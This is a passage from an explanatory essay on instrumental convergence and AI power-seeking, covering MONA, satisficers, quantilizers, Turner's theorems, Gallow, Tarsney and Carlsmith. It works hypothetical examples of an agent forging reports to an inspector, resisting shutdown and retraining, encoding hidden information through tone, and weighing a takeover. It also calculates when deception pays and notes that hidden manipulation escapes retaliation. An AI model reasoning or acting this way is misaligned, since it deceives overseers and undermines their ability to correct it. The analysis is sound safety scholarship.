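These experiments support the claim that a short horizon can stop training from rewarding an early step for what it makes possible later, but none tested whether an agent would manipulate a person. A short horizon's protection also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The model being trained learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy through its tone, so the cheating returned.

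An agent trained with MONA can also still gain by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well, and MONA doesn't prevent flattery that earns a high rating immediately. Farquhar and colleagues add that a system may learn to pursue long-term goals even if its training doesn't reward them. They also expect MONA to reduce performance, since an overseer would rarely approve of a brilliant move that no human understood. They don't recommend it for current systems, but present it as an option for much more capable ones.

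### Whether "enough" ends the pressure

A goal can also be limited in amount. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips and argues that even this agent might acquire resources without end. After making the paperclips, it could check that there were 32, and then check again. Suppose it scores 1 if there are 32 paperclips and 0 otherwise, and is 99% sure that it has succeeded. If a recount raises this to 99.9%, the agent's expected utility rises by 0.009. The next recount might add 0.0009, and the gains would keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

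Bostrom's argument requires that the agent lose nothing it values by continuing and have nothing better to do. If each recount reduced its utility by 0.001, the agent would do one and stop. But only losses that the agent counts can stop it. If it posted guards to keep people away from the paperclips, those people would lose something, but their loss doesn't count toward the goal of making 32 paperclips. An agent with a limit on how many paperclips to make can therefore still have a reason to control anyone who might interfere.

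The AI researcher Richard Ngo disputes how widely arguments like this apply. He says they imply dangerous influence-seeking only for agents whose goals are large enough in scale to benefit from influence, and which pursue it to extremes. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make it slightly more likely that at least one arrives. Most people don't, and Ngo suggests this isn't always to save money. They may think of the goal as getting a coffee, rather than as maximizing the probability of getting one.

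Ngo thinks AI systems could learn goals that are limited in the same way, though he is unsure whether they will by default. If a system earned rewards for solving maths problems and never had a chance to seize resources during training, it might learn the goal of solving problems by thinking about them. This doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, because his paperclip agent maximises expected utility by definition. Ngo and Bostrom disagree about which systems the argument describes, which depends on what training produces.

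Yudkowsky and Soares raise a further difficulty in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on their book's companion site. An AI may be able to satisfy most of its preferences with the output of a single power station, but if just one can always be satisfied a little more, they argue, the AI will prefer to spend all remaining resources on that one. The argument works for an agent that adds its preferences together, but like Bostrom's, it fails if the agent counts the drawbacks of using more resources as greater than the gain.

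Some preferences may be easy to satisfy without controlling anyone. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger, which good people feel too, though almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat. It suggests that developers satisfy such preferences so that an AI doesn't have to evade their control to satisfy them itself. However, limiting a reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will earn it as intended. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) examines rewards modelled on hunger, where the relief an agent can gain is limited to the need it started with. On several tasks, standard learning agents still triggered the reward directly instead of doing the task.

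Designers can also make the agent a satisficer, which takes the first action it finds whose value is above some threshold. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that agents with almost any goal have a reason to remove human override, concedes that a satisficer may be an exception. But a satisficer can still use people. In the ice-cream example, if the threshold is 0.5, taking the long path is good enough, but so is pushing the person into the river and then taking the long path, and the agent does whichever it considers first. If the threshold is 5, the only acceptable plan is to push the person and take the short path. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends some of the power-seeking theorems to satisficers.

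A quantilizer instead chooses at random from the best few per cent of actions. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action before the agent takes its goal into account, and keeps only the top fraction *q*. This makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. Suppose the base distribution is what human managers would do, and 1 in 1,000 would manipulate the inspector. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% would manipulate the inspector at most 1 time in 100, however many loads it would gain. A maximiser would do it every time if manipulation were the best plan. But over 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of manipulation, the chance that the quantilizer manipulates someone at least once is about 63%. A quantilizer that runs indefinitely therefore offers much less protection than one that makes a single choice.

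*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from. A base distribution copied from human behaviour would include whatever manipulation humans practise. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to ensure that the systems it builds are quantilizers.

Both methods make an agent less effective at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, which is why Google DeepMind doesn't expect them to be cost-effective in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a reason to accept some loss of performance. It analyses agents that maximise a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information, a sufficiently capable maximiser causes a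 catastrophe. If its capabilities are limited enough, an agent can use the same kind of proxy to do better than people do today.

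## Whether most goals favour gaining control

Limiting how far ahead an agent plans or how much it seeks usually makes it less useful, so it matters how many goals would favour control over people. If only a few would, designers could try to avoid them. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis suggests that a wide range would. Researchers have examined such claims mathematically by working out which choices suit most of the goals an agent could have.

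### A choice among four outcomes

Suppose an agent cares only about which of four outcomes happens, A, B, C or D, and we don't know which it prefers. We can model this by giving each outcome a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The agent has two actions. One leads straight to A, and the other lets it choose later between B, C and D. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so three quarters of goals favour the action that keeps three outcomes open.

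Now suppose the agent can bring about A, B or C without help, but D happens only if a particular person does something. If the agent could gain control of that person without losing any value, this would never hurt, because it could leave the control unused. On average it would help slightly, since the best of three random values averages 3/4 and the best of four averages 4/5. But the agent would benefit from using the control only if D is the best outcome, which is true for 1/4 of goals. The agent gains 0.2 on average under those goals and nothing under the rest. If the agent loses 0.1 in gaining control, D has to beat the other outcomes by more than 0.1, and the share of goals that favour gaining control falls to about 16%.

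The share would be much larger if control made more outcomes reachable. If the agent could reach three outcomes alone and nine only by using the person, 3/4 of goals would favour using the person. An AI might be in that position if it relied on people for electricity, repairs and physical work, as Bengio and colleagues expect an early advanced system would.

### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves general results of this kind using Markov decision processes, models with a finite set of states where the agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives each state a number. As in the warehouse example, the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ.

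Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here 𝒟 is a probability distribution over reward functions, and *V*\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent with reward function *R* would collect from state *s* onwards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

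Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent gets the same random reward forever. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

These figures depend on the distribution. If every reward function in 𝒟 rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore defined "most reward functions" without choosing one distribution. They start from any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states, and count the permutations for which each action is optimal. An action is optimal for most reward functions if its count is at least as high as the alternative's, whichever reward function they start from.

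In the first version of the four-outcome case, an agent that values A, B, C and D at 4, 3, 2 and 1 goes straight to A. But there are 24 ways to assign those numbers to the outcomes, and only 6 of them put the 4 on A. The other 18 put it on B, C or D, so keeping those three outcomes open is the better choice in 18 of the 24 cases. Any four different numbers would give the same result.

The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms and cannot come back. Everything it could do in the left room has a counterpart in the right room, which also offers something extra. Take any reward function that makes the left room strictly better, and swap the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart. The right room is now strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours the left room can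 be matched with its own reward function that favours the right. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the right room as the left.

Few environments match so neatly, but Turner and colleagues have a more widely applicable result for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, where γ equals 1. Only the states such an agent ends up in matter. A shutdown state is a single dead end, so if the agent could instead settle in several other states, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, letting a ghost catch the player leads to one game-over screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them are very different from Pac-Man's usual score.

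An agent that considers only the next step's reward has no such tendency. If each room's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent is as likely to enter a room with one exit as a room with a hundred. Even a far-sighted agent need not always increase its POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where doing so is a detour for most reward functions.

Real systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Roughly, a decision-maker is retargetable if changing some parameter, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to others. One of the paper's examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6, picks A if the number is 1, and otherwise picks B. Five of the six settings lead to B, although the rule involves no planning.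 A rule that always picks A is not retargetable, so the paper's result doesn't apply to it.

Turner argues in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that useful training processes are often retargetable, meaning that developers can change the resulting behaviour by changing what they reward. This is plausible because developers would have little use for a process that produced the same behaviour whatever they rewarded. The dissertation also shows that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake, much as the share of goals that favoured using the person grew when more outcomes required the person. But developers don't pick settings at random, so this share may differ from the probability that a system they train will seek power.

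### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow starts with an agent's desires instead of a definition of power. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with desires picked at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices Sia is more likely to make than if it chose at random.

Gallow makes three assumptions about Sia's desires. The expected value to Sia is the same for every possible world. A world's actual value to Sia is as likely to exceed this expectation by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount. We can't infer how much Sia values one world from how much it values others.

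Under these assumptions, in any one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two options, such as taking control of a person or leaving them alone. In the four-outcome case, gaining control without giving anything up never left the agent worse off, but Gallow lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about. For instance, an agent that wants the digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn people into raw material.

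When Sia has three or more options, it is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several worlds, and averages tend to be close to the middle, so a gamble is less often the best option. Suppose the values of worlds follow a normal distribution, and Sia has two options whose outcomes are certain and a third that leads to one of four equally likely worlds. Sia then chooses the gamble about 28% of the time and each of the others about 36%.

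Gallow argues that even if a world without people were more predictable, this might not favour getting rid of them, because a plan to do so would depend on how they responded, which might be hard to predict.

Sia is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can keep its present desires and choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two worlds, while changing them gives it a third world, where it has *a* and the new desires. If the values of the three worlds are independent and equally spread, keeping its desires is best 2/3 of the time. Gallow accepts that this might lead Sia to resist people who want to change it, but adds that people may help to satisfy its desires in other ways. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality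 doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of five days, and each day must either take the prize and stop or wait for the next. If the values of the prizes are independent and follow the same distribution, the chance that Sia waits on the first day is 4/5, because that is the chance that one of the later prizes is the best.

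Gallow gives a counterexample to reading this as a bias towards survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. The risky option can lead to many more choices, so a Sia that picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

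Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which are self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Becoming more intelligent, for example, may leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. Pursuing these things also has drawbacks. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to accumulate resources would delay the delivery. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but isn't likely to try to become a billionaire because it would take time and might fail.

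Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would find these costs low. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this claim assumes something about Sia's desires, which the argument was meant to leave open. The answer seems right about costs that depend on what an agent happens to want, such as time away from calculating pi. But an agent that can do in a minute what takes a person ten years loses less time for its other goals, whatever they are.

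Gallow also stresses that a choice can be more likely than it would be by chance and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion favour round numbers, but few will pick exactly 500,000,000. This weakens the claim that catastrophe is the default, but it doesn't make the risk small. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

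### Whether similar outcomes should count separately

Several readers who commented on Gallow's draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* objected to its assumption that how much an agent values one world is independent of how much it values any other. On that assumption, two worlds that differ by a single grain of sand are no more likely to have similar values than two worlds with nothing in common. The readers expected real agents to value similar worlds similarly.

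One of them proposed a test case. An agent spends a million steps editing a list of 1,000 numbers that describes the world. It can change a number by 0.01 at each step, or spend the first step improving its technology and then make changes of 0.1. Gallow's result implies that, between any particular sequence of small edits and any particular sequence of large ones, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But the reader pointed out that this doesn't tell us how the best sequence begins, which is what instrumental convergence is about. In the prize example, too, Sia is equally likely to prefer the first prize or the second, yet it usually waits.

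Gallow replied that an early step allowing more choices later is favoured because more plans include it, but disfavoured if those plans leave more to chance. Gallow didn't know which effect would be larger. The reader then suggested a fully predictable world with a constant number of available actions, where neither effect would apply.

In that version, improving the technology helps with most goals if similar worlds have similar values. Small edits keep the agent among worlds roughly as good as its starting point, while the larger edits that better technology allows let it reach much better ones. If each sequence of edits instead has its own independent value, improving the technology is no more likely to begin the best sequence than any other first step, because the same number of sequences follow each first step.

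The case for convergence can also be weaker when an agent values some outcomes similarly. In the four-outcome example, suppose B, C and D are almost the same outcome, so the agent values them almost equally. One of them is then the best outcome only slightly more than half the time, instead of 3/4 of the time.

Thorstad makes a related point against the theorems of Turner and colleagues. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

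One could accept that conclusion, but then designers would have an easy way to make dangerous agents retire. Or one could say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, and would value Dreamland about as much as being shut down. Thorstad finds this second answer appealing but thinks it undermines the original argument. If thousands of states can be treated as roughly one, we can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

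A defender of the theorems could answer that an agent's possible futures in the real world differ far more than sheep do, and in ways that matter for many goals. That seems likely, but it is an assumption about which differences agents care about, and counting states doesn't establish it.

Gallow defended the independence assumption as the most natural way to represent total ignorance about Sia's desires, and asked the critics to suggest a better one. One reader answered that any distribution over goals is arbitrary except the one training produces, and saw little reason to assume that distribution favours dangerous behaviour.

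### Why a vote of possible goals may not predict an agent's choice

Thorstad makes a similar objection to the argument from permutations. An agent maximises its own values, so we can't directly infer how it will behave from what it would do if those values were rearranged. What it would do under most rearrangements matters only if it could easily have ended up with one of them instead.

Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, and robbing her, at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who enjoys robbery and thinks helping is terrible, but Thorstad could not easily have become that person. Adding the options of blackmailing her, at −150, and murdering her, at −500, doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime. Yet 18 of the 24 ways to arrange the four numbers now give a crime the highest value. This is the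 same majority as in the four-outcome case, but here it doesn't predict what Thorstad will do.

The analogy is strongest for agents that reliably learn what people value during training. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent agent would be able to learn enough about morality to conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. But under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent could understand what people value without caring about it, and the example doesn't refute that.

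Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They suspect that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. The vote is then best treated as a starting estimate for someone who knows nothing about how an agent got its goal, and evidence about training should change that estimate. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which studies successive versions of the language model OLMo-3, similarly concludes that recent philosophical critiques leave the safety concern in place but "change the empirical burden".

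### Comparing positions by the power they give

Tarsney thinks the earlier theorems assume too much about agents' goals and environments, for example that an agent adds up discounted rewards over time. Tarsney's own framework allows any goal that ranks final outcomes, and doesn't require the outcomes' values to be independent. The random goals must satisfy only three conditions: no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of goals is ruled out, and the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally.

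Tarsney compares positions by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) they offer. A position gives an agent more power if the agent can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways.

| Measure of power | What the more powerful position offers | How often an agent with a random goal chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, plus others | More than half the time |
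| Interiority | Room to improve on each of the other position's lotteries in every direction | Almost always |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | More than half the time |

Free control over the person who can bring about D is a case of inclusion. A quarter of goals favour having it, and the rest are indifferent. Tarsney assumes that indifferent agents choose at random, so half of them take control too. That makes 5/8 of all agents, most of whom have no use for it.

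Money, energy and computing power can raise an agent's chance of success whatever its goal is. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept a small enough risk to gain this kind of power.

Tarsney also uses inclusion to argue that survival is a convergent goal. A dead agent can only do nothing, while a living one can do nothing or act. But Gallow's random agent has no general bias towards survival. The difference comes partly from what the agents can care about. If an agent cares whether it is alive, living and doing nothing is a different outcome from being dead, so survival no longer includes everything that death offers.

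Most real choices are between positions that each offer possibilities the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

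An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, does better in the position that lets it rule out the bad outcome, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6. A demanding agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, does better in the position that lets it make its favourite more likely, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position gives more power therefore depends on whether most agents are easily pleased or demanding, and we can't tell which if we know nothing about their goals.

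This problem largely disappears near absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power gets its favourite outcome, so no other position can be better. The ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as good. Tarsney expects most agents that maximise expected utility to find such power tempting, unless they already have very good prospects or the downsides of seeking it are too great.

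To see how much those exceptions matter, suppose an agent values four outcomes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If it does nothing, each is equally likely, so its expected utility is 0.5. If it tries to seize absolute power, success gives it 0.8 and failure gives it 0.2. Trying therefore raises its expected utility whenever its chance of success is above 1/2. If it could expect 0.6 from doing nothing, it would need a chance above 2/3, and if it could expect 0.75, above about 92%.

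The same agent might therefore attempt a takeover in one world and keep working in another. Tarsney thinks convergence would predict relatively little about AI agents in a world much like today's, where even the strongest agents can't hope for anything like absolute power and often take great risks in pursuing it. Convergence would predict much more if some agents became capable enough to have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

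### From keeping options open to controlling people

None of these results directly concerns control over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents. But they write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

Thorstad accuses them of shifting premises. The argument for existential risk has to show that an agent would pursue goals that would disempower humanity if achieved. The theorems mostly concern whether an agent would avoid shutdown, which becomes important once it is pursuing such a goal. An agent that seeks POWER is only trying to put itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which could include helping people or saving the whales.

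The objection is weaker when people are the obstacle. If an operator can switch an agent off, the agent keeps its other options only while the operator leaves it on. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. An agent that did this would be controlling a person in at least one respect, even if it had no other use for them. But it might not need to deceive the operator or take anything from them, because it could instead work well enough that the operator had no reason to switch it off.

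Keeping options open can even be a reason not to remove people. Gallow points out that other agents create decisions that wouldn't arise without them, so a future without people might contain fewer choices. In the four-outcome case, an agent that might later want D has a reason to keep the person willing and able to bring it about. This doesn't protect people in general, because an agent with other ways to get D would lose that reason.

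Whether one agent's power reduces another's depends on how far their wishes conflict. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but would accept anyone's suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. If they wanted different things and refused to give way, one could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others couldn't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal.

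An agent that can get D by asking can reach the same four outcomes as one that can get D by force. If the person would refuse, the agent can reach only three outcomes by asking, and it can get D only by changing the person's mind or overriding their decision.

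## Why a useful means may still go unused

Overriding someone's decision may not be an agent's best plan, even when it would get the agent what it wants. People, unlike physical obstacles such as gates, can notice, refuse, retaliate and stop cooperating. An agent may also never consider harmful plans because of how it chooses plans, or it may care about something those plans would damage. For any of these reasons, Goal Realization, the claim that controlling people would be useful for many goals, can be true even if Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents will try to control them, is false.

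### What an agent stands to lose

Suppose the agent that runs the warehouse wants the safety inspector to pass a building with a blocked fire exit. It could send a forged maintenance report. If the inspector believes the report, the agent ships 10 extra loads. If the inspector sees through it, the warehouse closes for a while and the agent loses 20. The agent could instead clear the exit, which takes time but still leaves it with a gain of 4. If *p* is the chance that the forgery works, the agent does better by forging the report when

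$$10p - 20(1-p) > 4$$

This is true only if *p* is above 80%. If getting caught carried no penalty, the condition would be 10*p* > 4, and anything above 40% would be enough. With a 60% chance of success, the agent would therefore forge the report if there were no penalty and clear the exit if there were one, although its goal is the same in both cases. The threshold also depends on how much the agent can gain honestly. With the penalty in place, the forgery would need a 90% chance of success if clearing the exit brought in 7 loads, but only 67% if the agent had no honest way to gain anything.

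A person who catches an agent lying is harder to fool again and can warn others, whereas a gate is no harder to open after a failed push. But people can respond only to lies they notice. Suppose the inspector punishes only one in ten failed forgeries and dismisses the rest as clerical errors. The agent then loses an average of 2 loads per failure instead of 20, and forging is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 50%. Fear of retaliation therefore protects people better against open coercion than against manipulation, which they often don't notice.

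Dealing with the same person repeatedly can make honesty more rewarding than deception. Suppose the agent can forge a report every week with an 80% chance of success, and the first failure ends the relationship, so the agent gains nothing more from the inspector. Over three weeks, forging earns about 20 loads on average and honesty earns 12. Over twenty weeks, forging earns only about 40 on average, because the inspector almost certainly catches the agent at some point, while honesty earns 80. A long horizon therefore gives the agent a reason to keep the inspector's trust, just as it gave the agent a reason to win that trust in the earlier example.

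An agent that knew when the relationship would end could do better still by being honest until the last four weeks and then forging every report. By then it expects fewer than 20 more loads from the relationship, so a one-in-five risk of losing them is an expected loss of fewer than 4 loads, which is less than the 4 extra loads it expects from each forgery.

All these results depend on what the agent would otherwise do. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that an instrumental reason is always a reason to do one thing rather than another. For example, a man called Brett is more likely to get whatever he wants by eating people than by eating poison, but this is alarming only if he has nothing else to eat.

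Sharadin applies this to Bostrom's claim that agents with almost any goal have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. The claim is plausible if the alternative is having no resources, but much less plausible if the alternative is a moderate amount, since someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million. Sharadin suggests that if every agent were sure of a moderate income, few would face the dangerous choice between extreme resources and none. Bostrom could answer that a million dollars would make getting the gum slightly more certain, but such a small gain would matter only if the agent gave up almost nothing to get the million.

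### How easy the classic argument makes it

Carlsmith examines these trade-offs in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). The paper focuses on an AI deciding whether to try to take over the world, but Carlsmith expects the framework to apply to milder cases too, including manipulating people. The framework assumes that the AI weighs its options roughly by expected value. Five factors then determine whether it makes the attempt, all of which appear in the inspector example.

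| Factor | What it measures | Inspector example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-takeover satisfaction | How much the agent values its best harmless option | 4 loads |
| Ambition | How much it values having succeeded | 10 loads |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it must do to succeed | None |
| Success probability | How likely it thinks success is | *p* |
| Failed-takeover aversion | How much it dislikes trying and failing | 20 loads |

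If the agent disliked forging a report as much as losing 3 loads, its threshold would rise from 80% to 90%.

Most of these factors get little attention in the classic argument for AI takeover, which Carlsmith finds in the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Carlsmith thinks this is because the argument assumes an AI that can take over very easily, with near certainty and in many different ways. Such an AI doesn't need to consider failure. If it dislikes killing or lying, it can probably find a route that it doesn't count as either, or build another system to do what it won't do itself. And since taking over has so few downsides for it, even a slight gain over its best harmless option is enough reason to do it.

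In one version of Bostrom's paperclip examples, an AI wants only that a single paperclip should exist, is 99.9% sure that one does, and could try to take over the world to check. If people would respond to a failed attempt by switching the AI off and destroying the paperclip, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. Carlsmith makes a similar objection to Russell's coffee robot, joking that the argument for seizing power would have to be "can't fetch the coffee if you're not god emperor".

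Even an AI that was sure it could take over might not want the result. Carlsmith compares being handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom with having to destroy it with nuclear weapons to rule it. Someone might gladly accept the first but have no use for the second. Taking over could also interfere with the AI's other goals. A person who wanted one paperclip and a week with their family would probably not leave home for a month of conquest to improve their chances of getting the paperclip. One reply is that a powerful enough AI could take over without causing such damage or giving up its other goals, but this assumes it has even more power.

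Carlsmith agrees that the situation would be extremely dangerous if an AI could take over that easily. The framework matters most for weaker systems, which might be deterred and could help people make later ones safe. One reader of the post was more pessimistic and expected such an AI to place almost no value on the harmless options people could offer it. In the inspector example, reducing the honest gain from 4 to 0 lowers the threshold only to 67%. But an AI that expects nothing from cooperating also loses little if people switch it off, and if it loses nothing by failing, any chance of success is enough. Offering an agent gains from cooperation can therefore also deter it by making failure worse for it.

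### Trade instead of force

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should make cooperation more valuable to AI systems. They consider AIs with roughly human-level abilities and goals that people don't share. Under present law, such an AI is its owner's property. The owner has good reason to replace it with one that does more of what the owner wants, and the AI has good reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. For people, an attack includes switching the AI off or retraining it.

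| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither did.

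The threat of retaliation can deter an AI from a small attack, but it can also lead an AI that attacks anyway to do so on a much larger scale. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that killed a single chief executive to avoid shutdown would face reprisals from a much wider group of people. An AI that attacked at all would therefore have reason to disempower everyone who might retaliate.

The two sides could not solve this with a peace treaty, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, so that the two sides could make small trades. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

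Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which they say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth a fraction γ of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. An agent that traded once a day would have to value next year's trades at least about 80% as much as this year's. A more impatient agent would still prefer to attack, unless the trades were larger or more frequent.

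Even with trade, an AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking, so each side has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing that people intended to cooperate. Their result also requires a series of trades with no fixed end, because either side may stop cooperating when it knows the relationship is nearly over, much as the warehouse agent did when it began forging reports.

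Evidence from human conflicts gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. But neither side in these cases could copy itself or quickly become far more capable than the other.

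Trade protects the weaker side much less when power is very unequal. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war between people and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would gain from a peaceful division that gave each more than that. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% from fighting and people could expect 4%. Peace would still be better for both sides, but people might have to accept less than a quarter of the resources to get it.

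People would also need to keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that people could do so without being better than AIs at anything. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour would lose $500 in earnings by doing it. She does better by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI with the goal of finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so it could use all its chips for mathematics.

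Trade restrains an AI only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. An AI that was short of energy would do better to maintain the servers itself, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Trade also wouldn't restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself. Salib and Goldstein write that if the first AIs people considered giving rights to were already that powerful, people would die whether or not they granted those rights.

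An AI that started out weaker could also use its legal earnings to become that powerful. Salib and Goldstein think rights would still usually reduce the danger, because in their model an AI without rights is almost certain to attack. But they acknowledge that other models of the conflict are possible. If an AI without rights would probably have left people alone, there is less reason to help it grow richer.

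A reader of Carlsmith's post argued that AIs might prefer trade for simpler reasons. War is expensive and risky, other AIs would fight back too, and an AI that sold its labour could lawfully buy "a gargantuan number of paperclips". The reader added that people already live among others who don't fully share their values, mostly without being violently disempowered. This is reassuring about agents of roughly equal capability, but less so about an AI that could easily defeat everyone else.

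Another reader replied that an AI could also gain control peacefully, for example by spreading an ideology that led people to starve willingly so that the robot economy could grow. Most attempts to influence a trading partner are far less extreme. For example, an AI under contract to deliver a vaccine may still be free to exaggerate the need for one. Trade gives an AI a reason to keep people alive and willing to deal with it, but the AI can still profit by manipulating what they agree to.

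### Whether most successful plans are dangerous

So far, we have assumed that the agent compares all its options and chooses the best. A real system may not do this. In Carlsmith's framework, an AI has to be able to plan, but its plans also have to determine what it does, and it has to stick to them long enough to succeed. People often fail at this, as when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. A language model may be able to write an effective plan even if it doesn't choose its own words by predicting their consequences.

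The agent also has to think of the harmful plan. Carlsmith notes that someone sent to fetch coffee doesn't normally consider taking over the world first. They would reject that plan anyway if they thought of it. But a person without a conscience might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour, even though the robbery would pay. An agent that leaves people alone for this reason may stop doing so when it becomes better at searching for plans.

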